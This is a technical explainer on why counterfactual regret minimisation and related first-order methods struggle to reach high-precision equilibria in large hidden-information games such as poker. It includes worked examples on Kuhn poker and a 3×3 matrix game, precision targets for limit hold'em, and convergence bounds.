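# Why counterfactual regret minimisation and other first-order methods struggle to reach high-precision equilibria in large hidden-information games

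## Hidden-information games and what counts as solving one

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) computes strategies for games where each player holds information that the opponent lacks. Poker is the standard example, and auctions and negotiations have the same structure. CFR repeatedly plays the game against itself and adjusts both players' strategies. Over many iterations, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced the method in 2007. The poker programs that beat top professionals relied on variants of it. Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, still describe it as the standard solver for games of this kind.

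*A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation* (Waugh, 2014) recounts that the earliest poker programs used off-the-shelf packages for linear programming, the optimisation of a linear objective under linear constraints. Iterative methods replaced those packages because they never need to write out the whole game in memory. An iterative method finds a rough equilibrium quickly, but each further decimal digit of precision can multiply the number of iterations by ten or a hundred. A linear programming solver can reach nearly machine precision if the game fits in memory.

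### Kuhn poker as a game tree

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) reduces poker to a game that a person can solve by hand. The deck has three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player antes one chip and receives one card, and nobody sees the third. The first player then checks (passes without betting) or bets one chip. There are five possible betting sequences.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Result |
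|---|---|---|---|
| check | check | | higher card wins 1 |
| check | bet | fold | player 2 wins 1 |
| check | bet | call | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | fold | | player 1 wins 1 |
| bet | call | | higher card wins 2 |

A game tree shows every way the game can go. Each node is a history, which includes everything that has happened so far, including hidden cards. A fictitious chance player moves first and picks one of the six possible deals, each with probability 1/6. The two players make the remaining moves, and every branch ends in a terminal history with a payoff to player 1. Player 2 receives the negative of that payoff, so the game is zero-sum. With six deals and five possible betting sequences for each, the tree has 30 terminal histories.

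Neither player knows exactly where in the tree they are. Histories that the player to move cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must behave the same way in all of them. For example, player 1 with a Queen cannot tell the deal Queen–Jack from the deal Queen–King, so those two histories form one information set. Each player has six information sets. Player 1 has one per card for the opening move and one per card for answering a bet after checking. Player 2 has one per card after a check and one per card after a bet. If the dealer showed player 1 both cards, each of player 1's information sets would split into two, and player 2 could no longer bluff.

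Nearly all the theory also assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did earlier. Farina notes in *Foundations of extensive-form games* (2024) that solving games without it can be intractable.

Kuhn worked out every optimal strategy. With best play on both sides, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which is the value of the game. Player 2 has a single optimal strategy, which includes bluffing with a Jack one time in three after player 1 checks. Player 1 has infinitely many optimal strategies. Player 1 can open by betting a King with any probability γ, provided that they also open by betting a Jack with probability γ/3 and, after checking a Queen, call a bet with probability γ/3 + 1/3.

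Real games are many orders of magnitude larger. *Minimizing Weighted Counterfactual Regret with Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2024) lists Kuhn poker at 58 histories (counting the two cards as separate deals) and Leduc poker, a common test game with two betting rounds, at 9,457. One late-stage fragment of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has 398 million histories but only 69,184 information sets. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) includes a poker game with about 4.3 trillion histories and 1.5 billion information sets.

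### Strategies as vectors

The oldest way to solve a game is to list every complete plan of action for each player and tabulate the payoffs. Even for a three-card game, Kuhn counted 27 plans for player 1 and 64 for player 2, which gives a table of 1,728 entries. The number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game tree, so this approach is impractical for large games.

A behaviour strategy is much smaller. It assigns to each information set a probability for each action there, and under perfect recall it loses nothing: Kuhn also proved that any distribution over outcomes that a player can produce by mixing complete plans, they can produce with a behaviour strategy. The trouble lies in the payoff formula. Suppose player 1 holds the Queen and player 2 the Jack. Player 1 checks with probability 0.6, player 2 bluffs with probability 1/3, and player 1 calls with probability 0.5 and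 wins two chips. This outcome contributes

$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5 = \tfrac{1}{30}$$

to player 1's expected payoff. Two of the factors, 0.6 and 0.5, are player 1's own choices multiplied together. An expected payoff full of such products is not a convex function of the player's probabilities, and the standard tools of convex optimisation no longer apply.

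The sequence form removes the products by changing the variables. A sequence is the list of one player's information sets and actions on the way to a position, and a sequence-form strategy stores the probability that the player plays all of each sequence. Player 1's vector $x$ has entries 0.6 for "Queen, check" and 0.3 for "Queen, check, call", which replace the separate numbers 0.6 and 0.5. Player 2's vector $y$ has an entry 1/3 for "Jack, after a check, bet". The contribution is now 0.3 × 1/3 × (2 × 1/6), with one number from each player and one from the game.

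For a vector to be a legal strategy, its probabilities must be consistent from one decision to the next. For example, the entries for "Queen, check, call" and "Queen, check, fold" must add up to 0.6, the entry for "Queen, check", and the entries for "Queen, check" and "Queen, bet" must add up to 1. These are linear equations, one for each information set, and any nonnegative vector that satisfies them corresponds to a behaviour strategy.

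The numbers that belong to the game go into the payoff matrix $A$, with a row for each of player 1's sequences and a column for each of player 2's. The entry for a pair of sequences is the payoff at the terminal histories where that pair ends, weighted by the probability of the chance moves; in the example it is 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. In Kuhn poker each player has twelve sequences plus the empty one, so $A$ has 169 entries, and 30 of them are nonzero, one for each terminal history. The whole game then becomes the problem

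$$\max_x \min_y \; x^T A y$$

where $x$ and $y$ range over the two players' sequence-form strategies. Player 1 picks the strategy whose worst case is best. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding*, use this formulation as the starting point for both iterative methods and linear programs.

In a matrix game, both players move once and simultaneously. This is the special case in which each player has a single information set, so $x$ and $y$ are ordinary probability distributions over the rows and columns.

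### Best responses and the Nash gap

A best response is a strategy that earns as much as possible against a fixed opponent strategy. A pair $(x, y)$ is a Nash equilibrium when each strategy is a best response to the other. Almost no iterative run ends exactly there, so a solver needs a measure of how far off it is, and the usual one is the Nash gap, the sum of what the two players could each gain by switching to a best response:

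$$\text{gap}(x, y) = \max_{x'} x'^T A y - \min_{y'} x^T A y'$$

The gap is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

*Regret Matching+* (Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2023) uses the 3×3 matrix game with rows (3, 0, −3), (0, 3, −4) and (0, 0, 1) to show that an update rule that is fast on most games can be slow on a tiny one. The row player maximises the payoff and the column player minimises it. If both choose uniformly at random, the three rows have expected payoffs of 0, −1/3 and 1/3, and the three columns have expected payoffs of 1, 1 and −2. The row player's best response therefore earns 1/3, and the column player's best response holds the payoff to −2. The gap between these two values is 1/3 − (−2) = 7/3.

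The value of this game is 1/4. The row player guarantees it by playing the rows with probabilities 1/12, 1/12 and 5/6, and the column player holds the row player to it by playing the columns with probabilities 1/3, 5/12 and 1/4. If both players play uniformly, the expected payoff is 0. That is close to 1/4 in a game whose payoffs run from −4 to 3, so a payoff close to the value is weak evidence that anyone has solved the game.

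The gap also bounds how far each player's strategy can fall short of the game's value. The uniform row strategy guarantees only −2, which is 9/4 below the value, and the uniform column strategy concedes at most 1/3, which is 1/12 above it. These two shortfalls add up to the gap, 7/3. So if the gap is ε, neither strategy falls more than ε short of the value against any opponent.

In a game tree, a best response must also commit to one action per information set. Suppose both players in Kuhn poker toss a fair coin at every decision. Player 1 with a Queen does not know whether the hidden card is a Jack or a King. Averaged over the two possibilities, a bet earns 1/2 and a check at most 0, so the best response bets. Repeating this calculation across all twelve information sets shows that player 1's best response earns 1/2 and player 2's earns 5/12, for a gap of 11/12. The calculation takes one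 sweep from the last decisions back to the first and requires no knowledge of an equilibrium or the game's value. This is useful because a game like Kuhn poker has infinitely many equilibria, so measuring "distance from the solution" would first require choosing one.

Papers define exploitability and ε-equilibrium differently, so careless comparisons can be off by a factor of two. Li and Huang follow the convention that exploitability is half the Nash gap, which gives 7/6 for uniform play in the 3×3 game. Zhang and Sandholm define it separately for each strategy, as the shortfall from the game's value, which gives 9/4 and 1/12 in the same example. They call a pair of strategies an ε-equilibrium when its Nash gap is at most ε. Another common definition allows each player to gain up to ε by deviating, so the gap can be as large as 2ε.

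### What a first-order method uses, and how fast the gap closes

A first-order method is an iterative method that uses the game only through payoff vectors. At each step, it computes $Ay$, which lists what each of player 1's sequences earns against player 2's current strategy $y$, and $A^T x$, the corresponding vector for player 2. It then adjusts both strategies slightly and repeats. These methods are called first-order because $Ay$ is the gradient (the vector of first derivatives) of the payoff with respect to $x$. Zhang and Sandholm reserve the term for methods that smooth the payoff function and treat CFR as a separate family, but CFR also uses the game only through these vectors.

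These methods scale because they can use $A$ without storing it. In most real games, a program can compute payoffs from the rules as needed, so it can calculate $Ay$ by walking the game tree, and its memory grows with the number of sequences. A linear programming solver ordinarily needs every nonzero entry of $A$ to be stored, and there can be up to one per terminal history. The hold'em fragment with 69,184 information sets has 261 million terminal histories.

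But a payoff vector gives little information near an equilibrium. In the 3×3 game, if the column player departs from the equilibrium strategy by moving one percentage point of probability from the first column to the second, the three rows earn 0.22, 0.28 and 0.25. The second row earns the most, though the row player chooses it only one time in twelve at equilibrium. The vector shows which change is currently profitable but not how far to go. At the equilibrium itself, all three rows earn exactly 1/4, so the payoffs no longer favour any row.

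How many iterations this takes depends on how fast the gap shrinks with the number of iterations $T$. Three rates are common in the literature. If the gap is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, each further digit of precision needs 100 times as many iterations, and if it is proportional to $1/T$, each needs 10 times as many. Under linear convergence, the gap shrinks by at least a constant factor in every iteration, so each further digit needs about the same number of additional iterations. In the figures below, the constant of proportionality is 1 and, for the linear case, the gap starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per iteration.

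| Target gap | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | $1/T$ | Linear, 1% per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | about 230 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | about 460 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 690 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1,380 |

Li and Huang's software runs one iteration of a CFR variant on a late-stage hold'em subgame in 0.397 milliseconds on a single graphics processor. At that speed, a million iterations take under seven minutes, and a trillion take more than twelve years.

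Linear convergence can still be slow, because its speed depends on the constant factor by which the gap shrinks each iteration. If the gap shrank by one part in ten million per iteration, each additional digit of precision would take 23 million iterations, and the $1/T$ method in the table would reach a gap of one millionth long before the linear one. The factor depends on the game through a condition number, a constant that relates distance from equilibrium to the size of the gap, and for some games it makes convergence very slow.

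Proven convergence rates are also worst cases. The average strategy in classical CFR is guaranteed to converge at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. This guarantee comes from a bound on regret, the amount by which the best fixed strategy would have outearned the strategies actually played. Modern CFR variants usually converge much faster than that. Zhang and Sandholm observed in 2020 that smoothing methods, which have guarantees of $1/T$ or even linear convergence, performed worse in practice than the newest CFR variants. A guarantee alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method, and so is a good record on other games, as the 3×3 example shows.

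Someone with a particular game, a computer and a target gap still has to choose a method that will reach that gap within the time and memory available. They also need a way to tell if the method they picked will fall short, preferably before it has run for a week.

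## Deciding how small the Nash gap must be

Poker researchers usually report exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where a "game" is one hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand, and it sets the stakes. Against an opponent who plays the best possible response, a strategy with an exploitability of 50 mbb/g loses one big blind more every 20 hands than an equilibrium strategy would. Players swap seats between hands, so Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, average the figure over the two seats, which makes it half the Nash gap.

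Studies of single endgames often divide exploitability by the money already in the pot. General work on algorithms tends to rescale the payoffs so that the largest absolute value is 1. In the 3×3 game that value is 4, so the gap of 7/3 for uniform play becomes 7/12. Dividing by the full range of payoffs, here 7, as some papers do, would give 1/3. In poker with capped bets, a player can lose at most 24 big blinds in a hand, so 1 mbb/g is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ after rescaling. In no-limit poker with stacks of 200 big blinds, it is 5 × 10⁻⁶. A rescaled gap of one millionth is therefore a stricter target in mbb/g for the capped game than for the no-limit game.

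### The lifetime test for limit hold'em

The best-known precision target comes from heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes and a capped number of raises. The value of a poker game is an average over cards and randomised choices, and it can be any real number. A perfect-information game such as checkers ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so a computation can settle its value exactly. For poker, Bowling, Burch and colleagues had to decide how close an approximation must come to count as a solution. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), they counted the game as "essentially solved" if a human lifetime of play could not show, at 95% confidence, that the strategy falls short of an exact solution.

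Their imaginary opponent knows the best response, never makes a mistake, and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, and a normally distributed total falls 1.64 standard deviations or more below its mean one time in twenty. The threshold is

$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds per hand.}$$

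An opponent with a true edge of this size would still have a one in twenty chance of finishing the lifetime with a loss. Bowling and colleagues rounded the threshold to 1 mbb/g, and their strategy, Cepheus, reached 0.986 mbb/g after 900 core-years of computation.

This solution is not exact. A program that played the best response at 1,000 hands a second would need about 19 hours, not 70 years, to detect an edge of 0.986 mbb/g with the same confidence. The best-response calculation measures the shortfall directly, without any play. The shortfall also leaves the value of the game uncertain. Bowling and colleagues proved only that the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g. The width of that interval is the Nash gap, about 2 mbb/g, or about 8 × 10⁻⁵ with the largest payoff rescaled to 1.

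The same formula gives a target for other uses. If σ is the standard deviation of one hand and N is the number of hands the strategy will play, an exploitability below 1.64σ/√N will usually go undetected. For a billion hands of limit hold'em, the threshold is 0.26 mbb/g, a quarter of the lifetime figure. A method whose gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ would need 16 times as many iterations to reach this threshold as to reach the lifetime figure.

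A program needs much less precision to be competitive in matches. In an extended version of the article, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) played older programs against Cepheus for two million hands each.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
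| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

The losses are uncertain by two to three mbb/g, and all are well under 50 mbb/g, a common benchmark for what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. Cepheus does not try to exploit its opponents, so it rarely took advantage of these programs' weaknesses. The 2009 program was the most exploitable in the table but lost less than its 2007 predecessor. Farina and Sandholm's *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2022) gives 0.1% to 1% of the pot as the precision generally considered suitable against top professionals in no-limit endgames.

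### Small gap, wrong strategy

The Nash gap measures money, so a strategy can be badly wrong and still have a very small gap. Suppose each round is Kuhn poker with probability one in a million, and otherwise both players receive nothing. If both players toss a fair coin at every decision, the gap is 11/12 of a millionth, compared with 11/12 in ordinary Kuhn poker. Rescaling the payoffs by the largest one does not expose the problem, because the largest payoff is still 2.

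Yet the strategies are far from equilibrium. Player 2 folds a King to a bet half the time, while player 2's only equilibrium strategy always calls with it. The ratio of the distance from equilibrium to the gap, which the condition number describes, is a million times larger than in ordinary Kuhn poker. Many decisions in real poker are rare in the same way. A particular pair of private cards comes up once in 1,326 hands, and every further card and bet makes the situation rarer. Since the gap weights each mistake by the probability that play reaches it, a solver can reach a small gap while its strategy for unusual situations is still close to arbitrary.

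Even a Nash gap of exactly zero allows mistakes at decisions that equilibrium play never reaches. In Kuhn poker, one of player 1's equilibrium strategies always opens by betting a King. Player 1 then never has to answer a bet after checking a King, so folding there is consistent with equilibrium. But if player 1 checks the King by accident and player 2 bets, folding loses one chip and calling wins two.

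### Uses that need a much smaller gap

The simplest case is finding the exact value of a game. A run on Kuhn poker that brackets the value between −0.06 and −0.05 has a gap of 0.01. That bracket contains the true value, −1/18, but also −1/17 and −1/19. A bracket from −0.056 to −0.055 excludes both of those. Comparing two versions of a game, such as one with an extra bet size and one without, requires a gap smaller than the difference between their values.

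A small gap is not enough to fix decisions like the fold with the King. Game theorists fix them with trembles, which require both players to take every action with at least some tiny probability, so that play can reach every decision. They then let that probability shrink to zero. The limit is a refined equilibrium, in which players act rationally even after mistakes. Players in a quasi-perfect equilibrium allow only for the opponent's future mistakes, while those in an extensive-form perfect equilibrium also allow for their own.

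The difficulty lies in how small the tremble must be. A linear program with a small enough tremble has the right kind of solution, but the theoretical guarantee can demand absurd values. For a version of Leduc poker with five card ranks, the tremble is around 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³, far below the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. Farina, Gatti and Sandholm, in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* (2018), found a way round this:

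1. Solve the game without trembles as a linear program, and use the resulting corner of the feasible region as a starting point.
2. Add a fairly large tremble, such as 1/10, and solve again. The solver returns another corner, together with its basis, the list of variables that determine it.
3. Test whether the same basis stays optimal for every smaller tremble, all the way down to zero. The test expands the optimality conditions as power series in the tremble and checks their signs.
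4. If the basis passes, calculate its limit as the tremble vanishes. If not, halve the tremble and solve again.

In the experiments, the procedure never needed a tremble below one millionth. On Leduc poker with nine ranks, which has 32,724 terminal histories, computing an ordinary equilibrium took 4.9 seconds, a quasi-perfect one 52 seconds and an extensive-form perfect one 23 minutes. The earlier methods had not finished after six hours. An average strategy from CFR cannot simply replace the corner, because it blends many strategies and so is not normally at a corner, which leaves no basis to test.

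Iterative methods can also approach refined equilibria by running on a game with the trembles built in, but a fixed tremble limits the precision they can reach. If the rules force a player to fold a King to a bet one time in a hundred, the player loses three chips each time, and more iterations can't recover them. A smaller tremble reduces this loss, but play then reaches the rare decisions less often, so their strategies improve more slowly. Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, adjust the trembles during the run according to a measure of how far each information set is from equilibrium. They use "exploitability" to mean the full Nash gap, so their figures need to be halved before comparison with most poker results.

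Limits on randomisation also call for exact methods. People are bad at randomising, and a deterministic strategy, which always takes the same action in the same situation, is easier to store and learn. Farina and Sandholm computed the best deterministic strategy for one player in eight no-limit hold'em endgames, using an integer programming solver and requiring every entry of the sequence-form vector to be 0 or 1. They certified that this strategy loses less than 1.74% of the game's value in every endgame, and less than 1% in the best cases. Establishing a loss this small requires even smaller errors in the values of both the deterministic and the optimal strategy. The runs took between ten minutes and 17 hours, and four of the eight endgames had a reduced menu of bet sizes. The result may not carry over to other games. In Kuhn poker, player 1's best deterministic strategy loses 1/6 of a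 chip per hand, three times the loss at equilibrium.

### Solving a simplified game too precisely

This assumes that the solver works on the game people will play. Full-scale poker is often too large to solve directly, so researchers solve a simplified version, called an abstraction, and use its strategy in the real game. They merge similar hands into one information set, or allow only a few bet sizes. The gap in the simplified game is then a poor guide to the gap in the real one.

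Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, measured the difference in Leduc poker, which is small enough for exact calculation. They solved each simplified game by linear programming, with a numerical error of about 10⁻⁵ thousandths of a bet per hand. When neither player could tell a private Jack from a private Queen, player 1's strategy had an exploitability of 272.2 in the real game, in the same unit. The simplification error was more than ten million times the numerical error, so precision beyond the first few digits was useless. When both players could tell all three ranks apart, the exploitability rose to 359.9.

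Even the choice among exact solutions mattered. In one case where only the opponent's view was simplified, the linear programming solver happened to return an equilibrium with an exploitability of 345.7 in the real game. The least exploitable equilibrium of the same simplified game had 232.9.

A matrix game from the same work shows how extra precision can do harm. The row player chooses between A, with payoffs (7, 2, 8, 0), and B, with payoffs (7, 10, 5, 6). In the real game, the best strategy plays B with probability 8/9 and guarantees 5.33. Removing the last column, as a simplification might, changes the best strategy to B with probability 6/11, which guarantees 6.36 in the simplified game. Suppose an iterative solver approaches 6/11 from above. The table lists how far each strategy falls short of the value of each game.

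| Probability of B | Shortfall, simplified game | Shortfall, real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 0.70 | 0.46 | 1.13 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 1.73 |
| 6/11 | 0 | 2.06 |

The strategy improves at every step by the solver's measure but gets steadily worse in the real game. The solver learns to exploit an opponent who cannot choose the last column, even though the real opponent can.

The same thing happens in limit hold'em. Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, plotted a CFR run on a simplified version of the game. As the run continued, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game but began to rise in the real game, where it was in the hundreds of mbb/g. They call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data too closely. Finer simplifications can still help. The year before, Johanson,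 Waugh and colleagues had measured more than three dozen hold'em strategies and found that those from finer simplifications were usually less exploitable in practice, although they did not always do better in tournaments.

Someone who solves a simplified game should therefore periodically compute best responses in the real game, and stop when exploitability there levels off or starts to rise. For limit hold'em, one such check took 76 processor-days in 2011, though it could finish within a day when run in parallel.

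Another option is to simplify only one side. Waugh and colleagues proved that if the opponent plays the full game, refining the player's own view can never raise the player's exploitability. The player's equilibrium strategy in such a game is also the least exploitable one that the simplification can express. CFR-BR, a CFR variant designed by Johanson, Bard and colleagues, applies this idea without storing the opponent's full strategy, by recalculating the opponent's best response in one sampled part of the game at a time. With the same simplification as Hyperborean 2011, it cut exploitability from 106.0 to 37.1 mbb/g. Extra precision is useful again for this kind of solver, but only down to the limit set by the simplification. Bowling and colleagues reached 0.986 mbb/g by solving the full game, merging only hands that differ by a swap of suits.

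## Running CFR and predicting how many iterations it needs

CFR splits the search for a strategy into many small problems, one at each information set, and runs regret matching on each. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published this rule in 2000. It has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the payoffs by a constant does not change its choices. This helps in CFR because payoffs can be far larger at one information set than at another, as Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*.

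### Three rounds of regret matching

After each round, the solver computes each action's regret, which is what the action would have earned against the opponent's strategy minus what the player's own mixture earned. It adds this regret to a running total for the action. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, the player chooses all actions with equal probability.

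The 3×3 game with rows (3, 0, −3), (0, 3, −4) and (0, 0, 1) is small enough to work through by hand. Both players start from uniform play and update at the same time. This version also resets negative regret totals to zero after each round, as the variant CFR+ does.

Uniform play has an expected payoff of 0, so in round 1 the row player's regrets are the payoffs of the three rows, 0, −1/3 and 1/3. The column player wants low payoffs, so their regrets are the column payoffs with the signs reversed, −1, −1 and 2. After the reset, each player has a positive total only on the third action, so both play it in round 2.

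| Round | Row strategy | Column strategy | Row totals afterwards | Column totals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0, 0, 1/3) | (0, 0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1/3) | (1, 1, 2) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | (0, 0, 1/3) | (3/2, 3/2, 3/2) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | | |

The column player is back to uniform play in round 4, but the row player still plays only the third row. The row player does not mix again until round 6, after the column player has cut the probability of the third column to 5/27.

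The solver outputs the average of each player's strategies, not the latest pair. Over the first three rounds, the row player's average is (1/9, 1/9, 7/9) and the column player's is (7/36, 7/36, 11/18). The Nash gap of these averages is 11/18, down from 7/3 after round 1.

### One iteration of CFR

Each iteration of CFR on a game tree has five steps. The example here is the first iteration on Kuhn poker, when both players choose between their two actions with equal probability at every decision. Player 1 has checked a Queen and now faces a bet.

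1. **Reach probabilities.** The solver sweeps from the root to the end of the game and calculates how likely play is to reach each history. It keeps each player's own contribution separate. The information set has two histories, one with a Jack in player 2's hand and one with a King. The deal (1/6) and player 2's bet (1/2) give each of them 1/12. Player 1's own probability of checking, 1/2, is not part of this figure.
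2. **Counterfactual values.** The solver sweeps back from the end and adds up the payoff of each action over the histories, using those weights of 1/12. Folding loses one chip in both cases, for a value of −1/6. Calling wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King, for a value of 0. The coin toss between them is worth −1/12.
3. **Regret update.** The solver adds the difference between each action's value and the current strategy's value to the action's total. Calling gains 1/12 and folding loses 1/12.
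4. **Regret matching.** The totals determine the next strategy, which here calls every time.
5. **Averaging.** The solver adds the strategy it has just used to a running sum, weighted by the player's own probability of reaching the information set.

The values are called counterfactual because they treat the player as having tried to reach the information set. The same update makes player 1 always open with a bet when holding a Queen, so player 1 never faces this decision in the second iteration. The regrets for this decision still change, because the weights depend only on player 2 and chance.

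The averaging step does use player 1's own probability of reaching the information set. At this information set, player 1 calls half the time in the first iteration and always in the second, but has zero probability of reaching it in the second. The average strategy after two iterations therefore calls with probability 1/2, not 3/4. Davis, Waugh and Bowling (2019), in *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints*, note that this weighting is equivalent to taking the plain mean of the sequence-form vectors.

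CFR stores two numbers for every action at every information set, the accumulated regret and the running sum used to compute the average strategy. The computation per iteration depends on the number of histories, though a solver can skip any branch that the opponent's current strategy never reaches. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, by Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, reports that on a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, the first iteration visited 142 million nodes and some later ones only 5 million.

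### Why the gap falls as 1/√T

The guarantee for CFR starts with a single decision. Let $R_a$ be the total regret of action $a$, let $R_a^+$ be the same number with negative values replaced by zero, and let $r_a$ be the regret from the new round. The proof, which Waugh, Morrill and colleagues (2015) write out in *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation*, follows the sum of the squared positive totals, $\Phi = \sum_a (R_a^+)^2$. After one more round,

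$$\Phi_{\text{new}} \le \Phi + 2\sum_a R_a^+ r_a + \sum_a r_a^2$$

The middle term is always zero. Regret matching plays each action in proportion to $R_a^+$, so the middle sum is a multiple of the player's average regret under the player's own mixture. That average is zero by definition, because regret measures each action against the mixture. Whatever the opponent does, Φ can grow only through the last term. With $n$ actions and payoffs that span a range Δ, the last term is at most $n\Delta^2$. After $T$ rounds Φ is therefore at most $n\Delta^2 T$, and no single action's regret can exceed its square root:

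$$\text{regret} \le \Delta\sqrt{nT}$$

Each new regret vector is perpendicular to the vector of positive totals. A walker who always steps at right angles to the direction of the starting point gets only about √T steps away after T steps. In the 3×3 game, the column player's totals after round 1 are (0, 0, 2), with a squared length of 4. The regrets in round 2 are (1, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to the totals and has a squared length of 2, so the new totals (1, 1, 2) have a squared length of 6. Round 3 adds 3/4 to the squared length, and the totals (3/2, 3/2, 3/2) have a squared length of 6.75.

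The same bound holds at every information set of a game tree, but a solver needs a bound on regret in the whole game. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues proved in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* that a player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets at that player's information sets. This is because the gain from switching to another strategy splits into gains at each information set, each weighted by the probability that the new strategy reaches that set, which is at most 1.

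This sum can be much larger than the true regret. In the first iteration of CFR on Kuhn poker, player 1 chooses actions uniformly at random and earns 1/8 on average, but a best response would earn 1/2, so the regret is 3/8. The counterfactual regrets at player 1's six information sets add up to 19/24, about twice as much. The three opening decisions account for 3/8. The other three contribute 5/12, even though one best response always opens with a bet and so never reaches them.

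The last part of the proof connects regret to the Nash gap. If both players update at the same time, the gap of their average strategies $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ is exactly

$$\text{gap}(\bar x, \bar y) = \frac{\text{Reg}_1 + \text{Reg}_2}{T}$$

as Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026) state in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*. In a zero-sum game one player's actual payoff is the other's loss, so the actual payoffs cancel when the regrets are added. What remains is $T$ times the best-response payoff against each average strategy, and that is the gap. In the three rounds above, the row player's regret is 1/3 and the column player's is 3/2. They add up to 11/6, and dividing by three rounds gives 11/18, the gap found earlier.

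Most programs update the players in turn, because this usually converges much faster. The equation then fails, because the two players' regrets are calculated from different pairs of strategies. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) reproduces an example with two actions per player in which both players have zero regret while the gap stays at 1/2. It also shows that this cannot happen with CFR or CFR+. The extra term in the equation measures how much each update improves the first player's payoff, and an update by regret matching never reduces that payoff. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the theory of alternating updates is still incomplete for several newer variants.

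### From the bound to a number of iterations

Together, the three results bound the gap after $T$ iterations, where $|I_1|$ and $|I_2|$ are the players' numbers of information sets:

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\Delta\,(|I_1| + |I_2|)\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

For a game with 1,000 information sets per player, three actions at each, and payoffs that span a range of 1, the bound is 2,000 × √3 / √T, or about 3,464/√T. It guarantees a gap of 0.001 after about 1.2 × 10¹³ iterations. Even at the 0.397 milliseconds per iteration that Li and Huang measured on a much larger poker subgame, that run would take about 150 years. A gap of 0.0001 would take about 15,000 years.

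In practice, CFR needs far fewer iterations than the general bound implies, and for larger games the bound becomes meaningless. In 2007, Zinkevich and colleagues solved a simplified version of limit hold'em with 57 million information sets. If each player has half of them, the bound after two billion iterations allows each player an average regret of about 53,000 small bets per hand (a small bet equals the big blind), although a player can lose at most 24. The measured exploitability in the simplified game was 0.0022 small bets per hand. Zinkevich and colleagues also proved a tighter bound specifically for poker.

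Much of the slack comes from adding up regrets that cannot all be large together. If Kuhn poker had 500 cards instead of three, each player would have 1,000 information sets, but the 500 possible hands would share a total probability of 1, so a mistake with any single hand would reduce the player's expected winnings only slightly. Lanctot and colleagues proved a bound that accounts for this by replacing the number of information sets with a smaller constant. In the 500-card game, the constants are 45 and 32 for the two players, instead of 1,000 each. With them, the calculation above gives 1.8 × 10¹⁰ iterations, nearly 700 times fewer.

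The proof also allows the opponent to choose the worst possible payoffs in every round, so the bound uses the full range of payoffs each time. In self-play, the payoffs of a player's actions change only when the opponent's strategy changes, and Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) explain in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* that gradual changes make payoffs predictable. Near an equilibrium, the actions a player uses also earn almost the same, so each round adds little to Φ. At the exact equilibrium of the 3×3 game, all the regrets for a round are zero.

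The bound also overestimates how fast the number of iterations grows with the size of the game. Under the bound, the number of iterations grows with the square of the number of information sets. Zinkevich and colleagues solved four versions of limit hold'em and, for three of them, plotted exploitability against the number of iterations divided by the number of information sets. The curves almost coincided, so the number of iterations needed to reach a given exploitability grew only in proportion to the number of information sets.

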